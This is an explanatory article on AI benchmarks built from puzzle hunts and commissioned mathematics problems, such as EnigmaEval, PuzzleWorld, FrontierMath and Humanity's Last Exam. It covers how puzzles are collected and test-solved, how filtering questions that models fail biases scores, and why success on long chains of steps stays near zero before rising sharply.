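# Benchmarks built from very hard multi-step puzzles: design, human solve times and the meaning of scores

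## Puzzle hunts and the benchmarks made from them

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They give every model the same problems, mark the responses against an answer key and report the share that were correct. Most benchmarks use questions that a knowledgeable person can answer in minutes, but a few use problems that take skilled people, often in teams, hours or days. The clearest source of such problems is the puzzle hunt, an event in which teams solve linked puzzles that usually come without instructions. Research mathematics is another source, since a benchmark's organisers can commission hard problems from professional mathematicians.

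Designers turned to problems like these because models had become too good at the easier ones. The standard tests of the early 2020s resembled exams: MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, MATH has problems from high-school competitions, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Once frontier models (the most capable available at a given date) answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch just below the maximum and no longer show which model is better. Researchers call this saturation. Scale Labs built *EnigmaEval* from puzzle hunts in response to it.

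Mathematics benchmarks also became more advanced as AI improved. In 2024 AI reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who went on to write problems for the benchmark FrontierMath, describes the benchmark's launch late in 2024 as a direct response to that result. AI could evidently solve the cleverest school problems, so the organisers wanted to test it on more advanced ones.

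Another complaint, besides difficulty, is that exam questions tell the candidate what to do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PuzzleWorld* that such tests measure reasoning only on problems somebody has already defined. In a puzzle hunt, the solver has to work out what the problem is before solving it, which they compare to scientific discovery and investigative work. The comparison is limited, because a hunt puzzle has an author who planted an answer and wants people to find it, while a scientist has no such guarantee. Still, exam-style tests do leave out the stage of working out what the problem is. *Thinking Machines* (2025), on how language models reason about mathematics, similarly argues that many older benchmarks fail to separate general reasoning from skill at spotting recurring templates.

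### What a hunt puzzle looks like

A hunt puzzle usually comes with a title, perhaps a line or two of "flavour text" (scene-setting prose that often contains a hint), and the material itself, which might be a list of clues, a page of pictures, a sound recording or a box of objects. Unlike in a sudoku, where everybody knows the rules, solvers have to work out what to do with the material. *An advertisement for what puzzle hunts are about* (vEnhance, 2023) describes hunt puzzles as usually having a word or phrase as the answer and usually giving no directions, with exceptions to both because puzzle hunts often break rules.

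Solvers don't know the method in advance, but they know the answer will be a word or phrase. They get it in the last stage of a hunt puzzle, called extraction, from the parts they have already solved. *Hunt Puzzle* on puzzles.wiki treats this explicit step as a distinguishing mark of the genre. For example, an ordinary sudoku ends when the grid is full, but in a hunt puzzle built on a sudoku, the solver still has to get a word out of the full grid.

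Extraction can take as long as everything before it. One puzzle at the 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt, a weekend event held every January at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, arrived as a box of entirely black jigsaw pieces. A solver remembered that the team's welcome kit included two ultraviolet lamps, and wondered about invisible ink. The lamps revealed stars and astrological signs on the pieces, and the team assembled the jigsaw in under an hour. According to ARGN's *Gotta Catch ‘Em All*, they then spent about another hour trying to turn the symbols into a word.

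### "Count on Them"

The following puzzle, invented as an illustration, is far easier than anything in a serious hunt but has the same parts. Its title is "Count on Them". Apart from that the solver sees four clues, each with the number of letters in its answer:

- Gallery contents (7)
- Cash (5)
- "___ of hand" (7)
- Wimbledon sport (6)

These are ordinary crossword clues. The third answer is SLEIGHT and the fourth is TENNIS. The first looks like ARTWORK, though EXHIBIT also has seven letters, and the second could be MONEY, BREAD or DOUGH. If the solver settles on ARTWORK and MONEY, they have four answers, but the page has no instructions for what to do next.

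Most people would try reading the first letters in the order given. This gives AMST, which isn't a word but looks like the start of AMSTERDAM, a false trail that could have a solver wasting a long time looking for the missing letters. Puzzazz tells solvers that, as a rule, a puzzle hunt has no coincidences, but concedes that unintended ones do occur and act as red herrings. Rearranging the four letters gives MAST, MATS and TAMS, with no reason to prefer one of them.

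The word "Count" in the title hints at numbers, and each answer has a number spelled out inside it: arTWOrk, mONEy, slEIGHT, TENnis. The clues don't mention this, so the solver has to work it out. Solvers who spot the pattern can then settle the doubtful clues by ruling out EXHIBIT, BREAD and DOUGH, which contain no numbers.

There is still a choice about how to use the numbers. In many hunt puzzles a number attached to a word tells solvers which letter to take from it, so an experienced solver might take the second letter of ARTWORK and the first of MONEY. But then SLEIGHT would need an eighth letter, and it has seven. TENNIS would need a tenth. That reading is dead, and the natural alternative is to treat the numbers as an order:

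| Hidden number | Answer | First letter |
|---|---|---|
| ONE | MONEY | M |
| TWO | ARTWORK | A |
| EIGHT | SLEIGHT | S |
| TEN | TENNIS | T |

The first letters now spell MAST, which is the answer. The alphabetical order in which the four answers were first listed was another hint. Puzzle writers often use alphabetical order to signal that the given order carries no information and that solvers should find another.

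Puzzles of this kind are common enough to have a name. ARGN credits the puzzle writer Foggy Brume with the term "ISIS puzzle", for identify, sort, index, solve. Solvers identify everything in the material, put it in the right order, take a letter or so from each item ("indexing") and interpret the result. Knowing the routine helps solvers by prompting them to ask what the right order is, but it doesn't give them the answer, and a hard puzzle can depend on something much stranger than a hidden number.

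In Mass Confusion, a puzzle from the 2026 Mystery Hunt, solvers were given dots on a map of Massachusetts and clues whose answers almost matched the place names. *MITMH 2026* (2026), a solver's account of the weekend, describes the team considering puns and near-rhymes until the author added a spreadsheet column for how local people pronounce each place. Locals pronounce Peabody something like "Pib-iddy", so SKI BODY (the answer to a clue about a corpse on the slopes) becomes SKIBIDI, an internet slang term. The flavour text had suggested that pronunciation mattered, but solvers had to work out the rest themselves.

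### From one puzzle to a whole hunt

In a hunt, the answer MAST would probably be used in a metapuzzle, which is a puzzle built from the answers to other puzzles. Suppose three more puzzles gave ARROW, FIGURE and LETTER. A team that writes all four answers side by side may notice that adding HEAD to each makes a new word (masthead, arrowhead, figurehead, letterhead), so HEAD is the answer to the metapuzzle. Real metapuzzles often use a dozen or so answers and have their own unstated steps.

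Teams can also backsolve, which means finding a puzzle's answer from outside constraints, such as its metapuzzle, without solving the puzzle itself. A team with only MAST, ARROW and FIGURE might already see HEAD, and could then try words that go in front of it as the fourth answer until LETTER turned out to be right. Hunters consider this fair play, and the 2022 rules on MIT's hunt site encouraged it.

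Backsolving depends on the answer checker. A team types a proposed answer into the hunt's website and learns whether it is right. Organisers usually limit guessing. In 2022, a team that entered five wrong answers to one puzzle in a fairly short time had to wait five minutes before trying again. This stops teams from running through a dictionary but still lets them try a hunch. *mh 2026* (2026), by a member of a 32-person team at the 2026 Mystery Hunt, describes a teammate who got tired of an interactive puzzle called Keep Going and typed in STOP, which was correct. A right answer is therefore imperfect evidence that a team solved the puzzle the way its author intended.

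The Mystery Hunt is one of the largest events of its kind. According to The Tech's *The Providence Bureau of Invest-Egg-Ations wins the 2026 MIT Mystery Hunt* (2026), over 5,000 people in about 280 teams took part in 2026, more than 2,400 of them on campus. MIT scheduled the start for noon on Friday 16 January. The prize, as always, was a coin hidden on campus and the duty of writing the next year's hunt. The winners received the coin at 3:05 on Sunday afternoon, after about 50 hours and about 230 puzzles. Fifteen teams had solved everything by noon on Monday.

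Solving 230 puzzles in 50 hours averages one every 13 minutes. That average is almost no guide to how long a single puzzle takes, because a team's members split up to work on many puzzles at once. Solving one puzzle typically unlocks another, so a team can keep advancing while it is stuck elsewhere, as The Tech points out. In *mh 2026*, two people finish one puzzle in 12 minutes. The same team never figured out Stray Child, a Japanese crossword where some of the answers didn't fit, and eventually backsolved it. In *MIT Mystery Hunt 2026*, Will (2026) describes being on a team with about 70 active solvers that filled in most of the same grid on Friday night, was stuck for over 24 hours and then backsolved it too.

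Team size varies from people who hunt alone to groups of well over a hundred. Extra people bring more knowledge, such as of K-pop or the board game go, and a fresh look at puzzles that have stumped others. In *mh 2026*, a solver describes identifying six of the eight items in one puzzle, thinking it was nearly finished, and then getting stuck, as did a second person who joined in. Others solved it the next afternoon. But large teams can also have trouble coordinating. Will recalls about six copies of one puzzle's grid in the shared spreadsheet, because people had duplicated it to try their own ideas, and nobody could easily tell which was up to date.

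Puzzle hunts appeal to benchmark builders because the puzzles are hard for capable people, draw on a very wide range of knowledge, and come without instructions for solving them. Each answer is also a short phrase, so a computer can easily mark it against an answer key.

### The benchmarks

EnigmaEval consists of 1,161 puzzles from eight sources, ranging from beginners' events to the Mystery Hunt. Scale Labs sorts them into a normal and a hard group. A hard puzzle has at least five complex steps and gives solvers little chance to confirm they are on the right track. The collection includes some metapuzzles, and for these the model receives the correct answers to the puzzles that feed into them.

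PuzzleWorld has 667 puzzles, all from Puzzled Pint, a monthly hunt for beginner and intermediate teams that also supplied part of EnigmaEval. Li and colleagues added a step-by-step written solution to each puzzle to see how far a model got as well as whether it finished. They also made everything public, unlike EnigmaEval at the time. Scale Labs released an open version of EnigmaEval in July 2026.

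FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. It is included here because of the human effort its problems require, though it has no connection with puzzle hunts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts a typical problem at several hours of work for a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics, and the hardest at several days. Since June 2026 the set has held 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, the top level. Unlike a hunt puzzle, a FrontierMath problem states exactly what must be found, and the solver has to work out how to find it.

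ARC-AGI-3 is a useful contrast because people find it easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells, in which the player has to discover the rules and even the goal by trying things. Human testers could solve all of the games, most in a few minutes. The foundation intended this, and its stated aim in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) is a test that is "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers also kept out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so that a player needs only basic notions such as objects, shapes and gravity. An ARC-AGI-3 game therefore comes without instructions, like a hunt puzzle, but requires no trivia or wordplay, so a model's failure can't be explained by a gap in its general knowledge.

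## How the puzzles are collected, written and filtered

Benchmark builders have three main ways to get very hard problems. They can collect puzzles written for a human event, as Scale Labs did for EnigmaEval and Li and colleagues did for PuzzleWorld. They can pay experts to write new problems, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath. Or they can gather many questions and keep only the ones that current models get wrong. The choice affects what a low score means, because a test built from questions that models have already failed will produce low scores at first, almost regardless of its subject.

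### Collecting puzzles from hunts

Of EnigmaEval's eight sources, Scale Labs puts five in its normal group and three in its hard group:

| Source | Group | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzled Pint | Normal | Monthly event in pubs and restaurants, for beginners |
| CS50x Puzzle Day | Normal | Annual set for small teams of beginners |
| Puzzle Potluck | Normal | Public hunt that ran four times, more competitive than Puzzled Pint |
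| Cryptic Crosswords | Normal | Mark Halpin's crosswords with unusual rules and a final extraction |
| CRUMS | Normal | Short hunt from 2020 |
| MIT Mystery Hunt | Hard | Selected puzzles from various years |
| Labor Day Extravaganza | Hard | Mark Halpin's annual online hunt for experienced solvers |
| Grandmaster Puzzles | Hard | A few hunt-style puzzles from a blog |

The benchmark launched in early 2025 with 1,184 puzzles, 949 normal and 235 hard. The open version has 23 fewer. A hard puzzle is supposed to be long, be difficult to check along the way, and hide its intermediate answers in its theme. But the table assigns difficulty by event, so an easy Mystery Hunt puzzle would count as hard unless the selection left it out.

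Scale Labs took the puzzles and their solutions from the events' online archives. It left out any that needed sound, video or interaction, because the models of the time couldn't handle them, so an interactive puzzle like Keep Going would not have qualified. It also left out most metapuzzles, keeping 77 that could be solved with only the titles and answers of the puzzles feeding into them. These exclusions make EnigmaEval easier for models than the hunts it comes from, and a model that solved all of it might still be unable to get through a real Mystery Hunt.

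Because of copyright, Scale Labs used only puzzles whose authors had given permission or released them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a work on stated conditions. Mark Halpin gave permission for a large body of work, including cryptic crosswords, Labor Day Extravaganzas and Mystery Hunt puzzles. His habits as a puzzle writer therefore strongly influence the benchmark, especially the hard group.

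Human annotators then made a second version of every puzzle, with the text typed out, the images placed in order and anything that identified the source removed, because Scale Labs found the layouts too complicated to transcribe automatically. Having both versions helps researchers tell a failure of reasoning from a failure to read the page. If a model solves the transcription but not the original PDF, it probably had trouble reading the document.

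To build PuzzleWorld, Li and colleagues started with more than 700 Puzzled Pint puzzles from 2010 to 2025. They removed puzzles that had incomplete solutions, had more than one correct answer or required physical activity, which left 667. They kept the original page images because the layout is often part of the puzzle. To test whether using images put models at a disadvantage, they typed out a small sample of text-only puzzles and gave both versions to OpenAI's o3. The difference was not statistically significant, although a few puzzles went from partly to fully solved when typed out.

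The annotators split each written solution into steps, each with an operation and its result. "Count on Them", the example puzzle in the previous section, might have four steps: answer the clues, find the number hidden in each answer, sort the answers by number and read off MAST. PuzzleWorld's solutions average 5.4 steps, and some have as many as 30.

GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first read all of these annotations and flagged about 12% as ambiguous or illogical. Two people then independently reviewed the flagged ones, and the team changed about 11% of the whole set, so most of the flags were justified. Because GPT-4o could have missed errors, Li and colleagues also checked a random 5% of the puzzles by hand and judged 96.5% of those annotations correct. If the rest are about as good, some two dozen faulty annotations remain, though a sample of about 33 puzzles is too small for a precise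 estimate.

They considered adding Mystery Hunt puzzles but left them out of the first release. Using them would have required each author's permission, and many of the puzzles use sound, websites or physical objects. They also thought they would learn little from much harder puzzles while models were still struggling with ones for beginners. This last reason weakens as models improve.

### What test-solving adds

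A benchmark made from hunt puzzles benefits from the test-solving that hunt writers organize before the event. Writers are poor judges of whether their own clues are sufficient because they already know how the puzzle works. They therefore give a draft to people who haven't seen the answer, find out where those people get stuck, and revise it.

*Mystery Hunt 2023*, an account by a member of that year's writing team, describes the usual process. An author proposes an idea and develops it with an editor. Because the metapuzzle needs particular answers, the editor assigns one from a pool, and the author writes a draft around it. Each puzzle then normally needs two clean test-solves (roughly, ones where the testers finish without being rescued), and more if the draft changes a lot. Testers also rate the puzzle from 1 to 6 for fun and for difficulty. Afterwards the author writes out the full solution,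 somebody formats the puzzle for the website, and a fact-checker looks for typos and mistakes.

The team behind the 2024 Mystery Hunt moved fact-checking ahead of testing. Widerman (2024), who led the fact-checkers, explains in *Post to be Named Later* that solvers look for anything odd on the page as a way into a puzzle, so a stray full stop or a word in the wrong font can lead them to pursue a theory the author never intended. That wastes a test, and testers are scarce because nobody can test the same puzzle fresh twice. Fact-checkers worked through each draft with the solution, confirming that every clue was accurate and unambiguous.

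Testing showed that one of Widerman's own puzzles, Good Company, had too few clues. It consisted of recorded radio adverts for joke shops from the animated series *Bob's Burgers*, and solvers had to use the phone numbers in the adverts to pick out words from the scripts. Widerman thought this was easy and resented the editors' requests for more clues. But few testers had heard of the programme, and those who thought of using the phone numbers often tried to pick out letters instead of words. The session lasted several days, with hints at every step. Widerman concluded that authors can easily give too few clues while believing a puzzle is far too obvious. After more changes, two groups tested the final draft and gave it high marks for fun.

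Editors can also ask for signs that a solver is on the right path, since a solver may otherwise abandon the right idea. vEnhance advises puzzle authors to do whatever they can to confirm correct steps. In "Count on Them", for example, all four answers contain a number, which would be an unlikely coincidence if numbers were irrelevant.

Puzzled Pint starts testing its puzzles at least twelve weeks before an event, according to its *Editing and Testing Process*. The headquarters team in Portland solves the set, then testers abroad look for idioms, rhymes and local knowledge that would shut out people in other countries. Two rounds of general testing follow, often with 10 to 15 team tests, to measure how long the puzzles take and how hard and enjoyable they are. According to Puzzled Pint's authoring guide, beginners should finish a whole set within 120 minutes, intermediate teams within 90 and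 experts within 60. The guide also rules out deliberate red herrings and requires an answer that solvers will recognise as an answer.

All this gives a benchmark evidence that people can solve the puzzle from the page they are given and that its clues lead to one answer, as well as difficulty ratings from people who tried it. PuzzleWorld uses Puzzled Pint's ratings unchanged. Li and colleagues found that o3, a model from 2025, did worse on puzzles rated harder, solving 18% of the easy puzzles, 15% of the medium ones and 10% of the hard ones.

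"Hard" means something quite different in PuzzleWorld than in EnigmaEval. Puzzled Pint's testers rate difficulty on a five-point scale, and the editors ask for changes to any puzzle rated above 4 or below 1.5. So PuzzleWorld's hard puzzles are the harder end of a range for beginners, while EnigmaEval counts every Puzzled Pint puzzle as normal.

Even careful test-solvers can misjudge difficulty. Many solvers thought the 2023 Mystery Hunt was too hard, and *Mystery Hunt 2023* describes it the same way, although the testing had looked much the same as in 2021. Most of the individual puzzles its writer saw seemed defensible, but nobody had tested all of them, and they were too hard on average. Testers can also explain away their own difficulties. *A Prelude to the Inevitable Long Post About MIT Mystery Hunt 2023* (2023) recalls a puzzle from ten years earlier called Infinite Cryptogram. The post's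 author, then a new student, spent nine hours over a week testing it and reported that it seemed long, but assumed that a "real programmer" would be much quicker.

Widerman estimates that writing a Mystery Hunt takes thousands of hours, all unpaid, which a benchmark builder could hardly afford to buy. Existing puzzles are free, but they are already public. Puzzled Pint, for example, posts its solutions the day after each event, so they may be in a model's training data.

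### Commissioning problems from mathematicians

Paying for new problems avoids that difficulty and lets the organisers choose the subject, the level and the form of the answer. For *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) recruited more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners. Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression.

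Those requirements exclude much of what mathematicians do, since they usually produce proofs, and a program can't check an ordinary written proof against an answer key. A FrontierMath author has to turn the mathematics into a question with a definite result. For instance, the author might ask how many objects of some kind exist instead of asking for a proof that there are only finitely many.

A checkable answer can still be easy to guess. If the count in that question were 2, a model could get it right without doing the mathematics. FrontierMath's rules therefore ask for answers that are large numbers or complicated objects, with less than a 1% chance of a correct guess, and reviewers look for shortcuts that would avoid the intended work. For example, one of the public sample problems had the answer 281,718,171,540 before Epoch AI corrected its wording, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath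 Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In the current version, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains, and can run code while working on the problem.

The original collection had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the lower three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's early recruitment notice, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered $300 for the easiest acceptable questions and up to $1,000 for the hardest.

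For Tier 4, the organisers changed the terms and paid $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini couldn't solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Contributors signed a non-disclosure agreement and discussed problems only over the encrypted messaging app Signal, for fear that a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it. Progress was slow, so in May 2025 Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. They worked in groups of six, trying to write problems they could solve but o4-mini couldn't.

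Finding questions that the model would fail was harder than the group expected. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, tried a question that he considered a good problem for a doctoral student, and the model solved it in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten questions that the model failed. Epoch AI explicitly asked participants to help one another make their problems resistant to the models' current strategies, and when the judges awarded a prize, they considered which problems AI would likely take longest to solve.

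Commissioned problems haven't been test-solved the way hunt puzzles have. Besiroglu and colleagues describe how expert reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about 5% of problems. That estimate proved much too low when Epoch AI's 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of problems. Having another mathematician solve every problem from scratch would presumably catch more errors, but the problems are so long that this could cost nearly as much as writing them.

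Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark, yet the company has privileged access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems reserved for independent testing. Many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about this, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more clearly.

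*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent mathematics competitions, objects to private benchmarks because outsiders can't verify the results, the owners may give some companies access and not others, and few groups can afford the cost. It instead collects existing problems from competitions and runs models on them soon after each event. This provides new problems cheaply, but they are only as hard as the organisers chose to make them for human contestants.

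Epoch AI has since tried commissioning problems to which nobody knows the answer. *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a collection of these open problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. This can work because checking a solution is sometimes much easier than finding one. For example, multiplying two numbers immediately confirms that they are factors of a third, even if nobody had been able to find them. A mathematician confirms any solution the program accepts before it counts towards the published total.

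### Keeping only what models get wrong

Tier 4's reward combined commissioning with a filter, which other benchmarks have applied on a much larger scale. Nearly 1,000 contributors from over 500 institutions wrote the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than a hundred subjects. A prize pool of $500,000 paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

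Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on several frontier models. If a model answered correctly, the question was rejected. Because guessing sometimes works on multiple-choice questions, those passed only if the models did worse on average than random choice. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

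*QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, turned filtering into a game. Contributors could test a question on four weaker models while writing it and see the responses. They then earned more points for each frontier model that failed the question, and a public leaderboard listed the top scorers.

Filtering out questions that current models can already answer is easy and works in any subject, but it biases the scores. Suppose a model's chance of solving a question averages 0.3 across 1,000 questions. The organisers run it once, discard the 300 or so it solves and keep the 700 or so it fails. Its score on the kept questions in that run is therefore 0%. Its score on a second run would depend on why it failed the first time.

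If every question had the same chance of 0.3, the failures were just bad luck. The model will solve about 210 of the 700 on a second try, a score of 30%, and the filter has not made the test harder at all. At the other extreme, the model may always solve the same 300 questions and never solve the other 700, in which case its second score is zero. Most real cases should fall between these, with some questions more within the model's reach than others:

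| The model's chance on each of 1,000 questions | Questions kept | Solved on a second try | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on all of them | 700 | 210 | 30% |
| 0.5 on half, 0.1 on the other half | 700 | 170 | 24% |
| 1 on 300, 0 on the other 700 | 700 | 0 | 0% |

If the model solves a question with chance p, the question survives the filter with chance 1 − p, and the chance that it survives and the model then solves it is p(1 − p). Dividing the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions by the average of 1 − p gives an expected second score of m − v/(1 − m), where m is the mean of the model's chances and v is their variance. The filter therefore lowers the expected score by v/(1 − m), which is zero if the model has the same chance on every question and, for a given m, grows as the chances vary more.

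Repeating the filter lowers the score further if the model's chance of success differs from question to question. In the middle row of the table, keeping only questions that the model fails three times in a row would leave about 427, and the model would score about 16% on the next try. In the top row, the score would stay at 30% however many times the organisers repeated the filter.

Two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 in 2025 give a small example of how removing problems a model has already solved can lower its score on a later run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that each run solved six of 48 problems, or 12.5%, and that together they solved eight. If Epoch AI had removed the six problems solved in the first run, the second would have solved two of the remaining 42, or about 5%. The expected number would be about five if the model were equally likely to solve every problem,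 and zero if it always solved the same ones. The model was therefore more likely to solve some problems than others, but chance also affected which ones it solved.

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. If a second model also solves 30% of the original 1,000 questions, but its strengths are unrelated to the filter model's, it will score about 30% on the 700 kept questions. The filter model will score zero if it fails the same questions each time, and a reader would think the second model far superior. Real models' strengths tend to overlap more than this, which shrinks the gap. Filtering with several models spreads the handicap among them, but models that weren't used still have an advantage, including any released later.

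Faulty questions also pass the filter unusually easily. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question stays in. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the model solves 30% of the rest. The filter keeps 715 questions, and the share of bad ones rises from 5% to 7%. If a stronger model solves 80% of the sound questions, 240 remain and 21% of those are bad. Filtering with a better model therefore makes the benchmark more dependent on the human reviewers who check the questions afterwards.

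Phan and colleagues acknowledge the main bias, describing the low scores in their first results (2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for OpenAI's o1) as "partially by design". They attribute the remaining correct answers to randomness in the models' responses, and left those questions in instead of filtering harder. They warn that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. A near-zero score at launch therefore shows that the filter worked, but it can't by itself show how far models are from expert ability in the subjects tested.

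When Scale Labs ran twelve models from 2024 and early 2025 on EnigmaEval's 235 hard puzzles, eleven solved none, and the other averaged 0.14% over three runs. Filtering can't explain those zeros, because EnigmaEval's selection criteria covered format, copyright and dependence on other puzzles, and did not require that a model fail.

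## Why long chains of hidden steps are hard

Part of the reason for those zeros is that a hard EnigmaEval puzzle has at least five steps, and a solver who gets any of them wrong usually ends up with the wrong answer. Multi-step difficulty means that the answer depends on a chain of results, each built on the one before, and the chain can be hard even if every step is easy.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying them out). Long division is all execution, because the method is known. In a hunt puzzle the plan is hidden, so solvers have to find each step before they can carry it out.

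### Four other ways to be hard

A problem can also be hard because it needs obscure knowledge, has a very long input, contains hard-to-read images or requires a large search. These difficulties are different from multi-step difficulty, but real puzzles often mix them.

A question about an obscure fact can be hard in a single step, because anyone who doesn't know the fact and can't look it up is stuck, however well they reason. Mass Confusion, the Mystery Hunt puzzle about place names in Massachusetts, is harder to classify. It needs local knowledge of how people pronounce Peabody, but a solver could look that up quickly after realising that pronunciation mattered. An experimenter could give solvers a list of pronunciations to see whether they then finish, but the list would also give away the hidden step.

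Long input can make a problem hard even when it has few steps. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* tests this with questions about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The best score is 88.7%, so strong models can mostly handle far more text than a typical hunt puzzle contains.

A modest amount of extra input can make a model fail more often at the same steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a starting number and two lists of numbers, and asked it to work through the lists by multiplying and adding. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a follow-up experiment, the longer lists in the prompt, which added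 144 tokens, accounted for most of the drop. On a second model, they accounted for about half. Longer problems usually have more input as well as more steps, so a lower score on them can't be attributed to the extra steps alone.

Scale Labs' typed-out puzzles help separate hard perception from hard reasoning, but they only cover what is on the page at the start. Solvers often make new pictures as they go. In PuzzleWorld, Li and colleagues found that about 12% of the annotated steps produce something visual. In one puzzle, solvers trace a path through a grid after solving its clues. A model with a perfect transcription of the page could still fail there by losing track of the path's shape.

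The amount of search a puzzle requires can be unrelated to the number of steps in its solution. Factoring a huge number is one well-defined task with an enormous number of candidates. In Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes over a million moves, but a known rule gives every move, so no search is needed.

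Hunt puzzles are harder to classify, because the amount of search depends on whether solvers can check each step before moving on. Suppose a puzzle has four steps, with ten plausible things to try at each. If solvers can check each step, they need at most 40 tries. If they can check only the final answer, they may have to try 10,000 combinations.

### The arithmetic of a chain

In the simplest model of a chain, the solver has the same chance p of getting each of the n steps right, regardless of what happened at the others, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is pⁿ.

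| Steps | p = 0.60 | p = 0.83 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 83% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 8% | 39% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 16% | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 0.4% | 4% | 74% |

Scores on final answers can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise fast. On 30-step problems, improving p from 0.50 to 0.80 raises the expected score from almost zero to 0.1%, so a model would probably score zero on a 200-problem test both times. Improving p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises the expected score from 4% to 74%. When all the models score near zero, the test can't rank them, which researchers call a floor effect. When scores do rise, a model may seem to have improved suddenly even if it has been getting steadily better at each step.

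EnigmaEval's early results are compatible with this. OpenAI's o1 solved about 7% of the normal puzzles, according to Scale Labs, and none of the 235 hard ones. If the hard puzzles took ten steps each, a model that got each step right half the time would solve about one in a thousand, and so probably none of the 235. A score of zero therefore doesn't show whether a model gets half the steps right or almost none.

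Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how long a chain a model can manage. If pⁿ equals a target success rate s, then n = ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, n is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the manageable chain ten times longer, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

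### Checking and trying again

So far the solver has had one attempt at each step. If they can tell that a step has gone wrong and try it once more, the step fails only when both attempts fail, so its chance of success rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.60 this is 0.84, which raises the success rate on a five-step puzzle from 8% to 42%. At p = 0.90 it is 0.99, which raises the success rate on a 30-step puzzle from 4% to 74%.

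Checking only the final answer helps much less, because a solver who gets it wrong has to redo the whole chain, including the steps that were right. Two complete attempts give a 15% chance of solving the five-step puzzle and an 8% chance of solving the 30-step puzzle.

Scale Labs describes its hard puzzles as having "minimal verification", which makes long chains of steps much harder to complete. If two puzzles had the same five steps, each with a 0.60 chance of success at the first attempt, solvers would be about five times as likely to solve the one that let them check and retry each step.

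Repeating a step can partly replace checking it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models play Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, making a fresh request for every move. Their system collected answers for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model picks the right move with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right move wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the system would make about one mistake in 96 million moves and have a 99% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without one. The real system completed them without a mistake, at a time when leading models working alone failed beyond five or six disks.

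Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If p is 0.40, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 16%. Hunt puzzles often have tempting false trails, like AMSTERDAM in "Count on Them". If most attempts follow a false trail, voting makes the error more likely.

### Does each step fail at the same rate?

The formula pⁿ assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step. Much of the evidence on whether it is comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR recorded how long people took to do software tasks and how often models completed the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) summarises each model by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

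Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with each fixed increase in task length, and doubling the length squares the success rate. A model that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, and it fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve.

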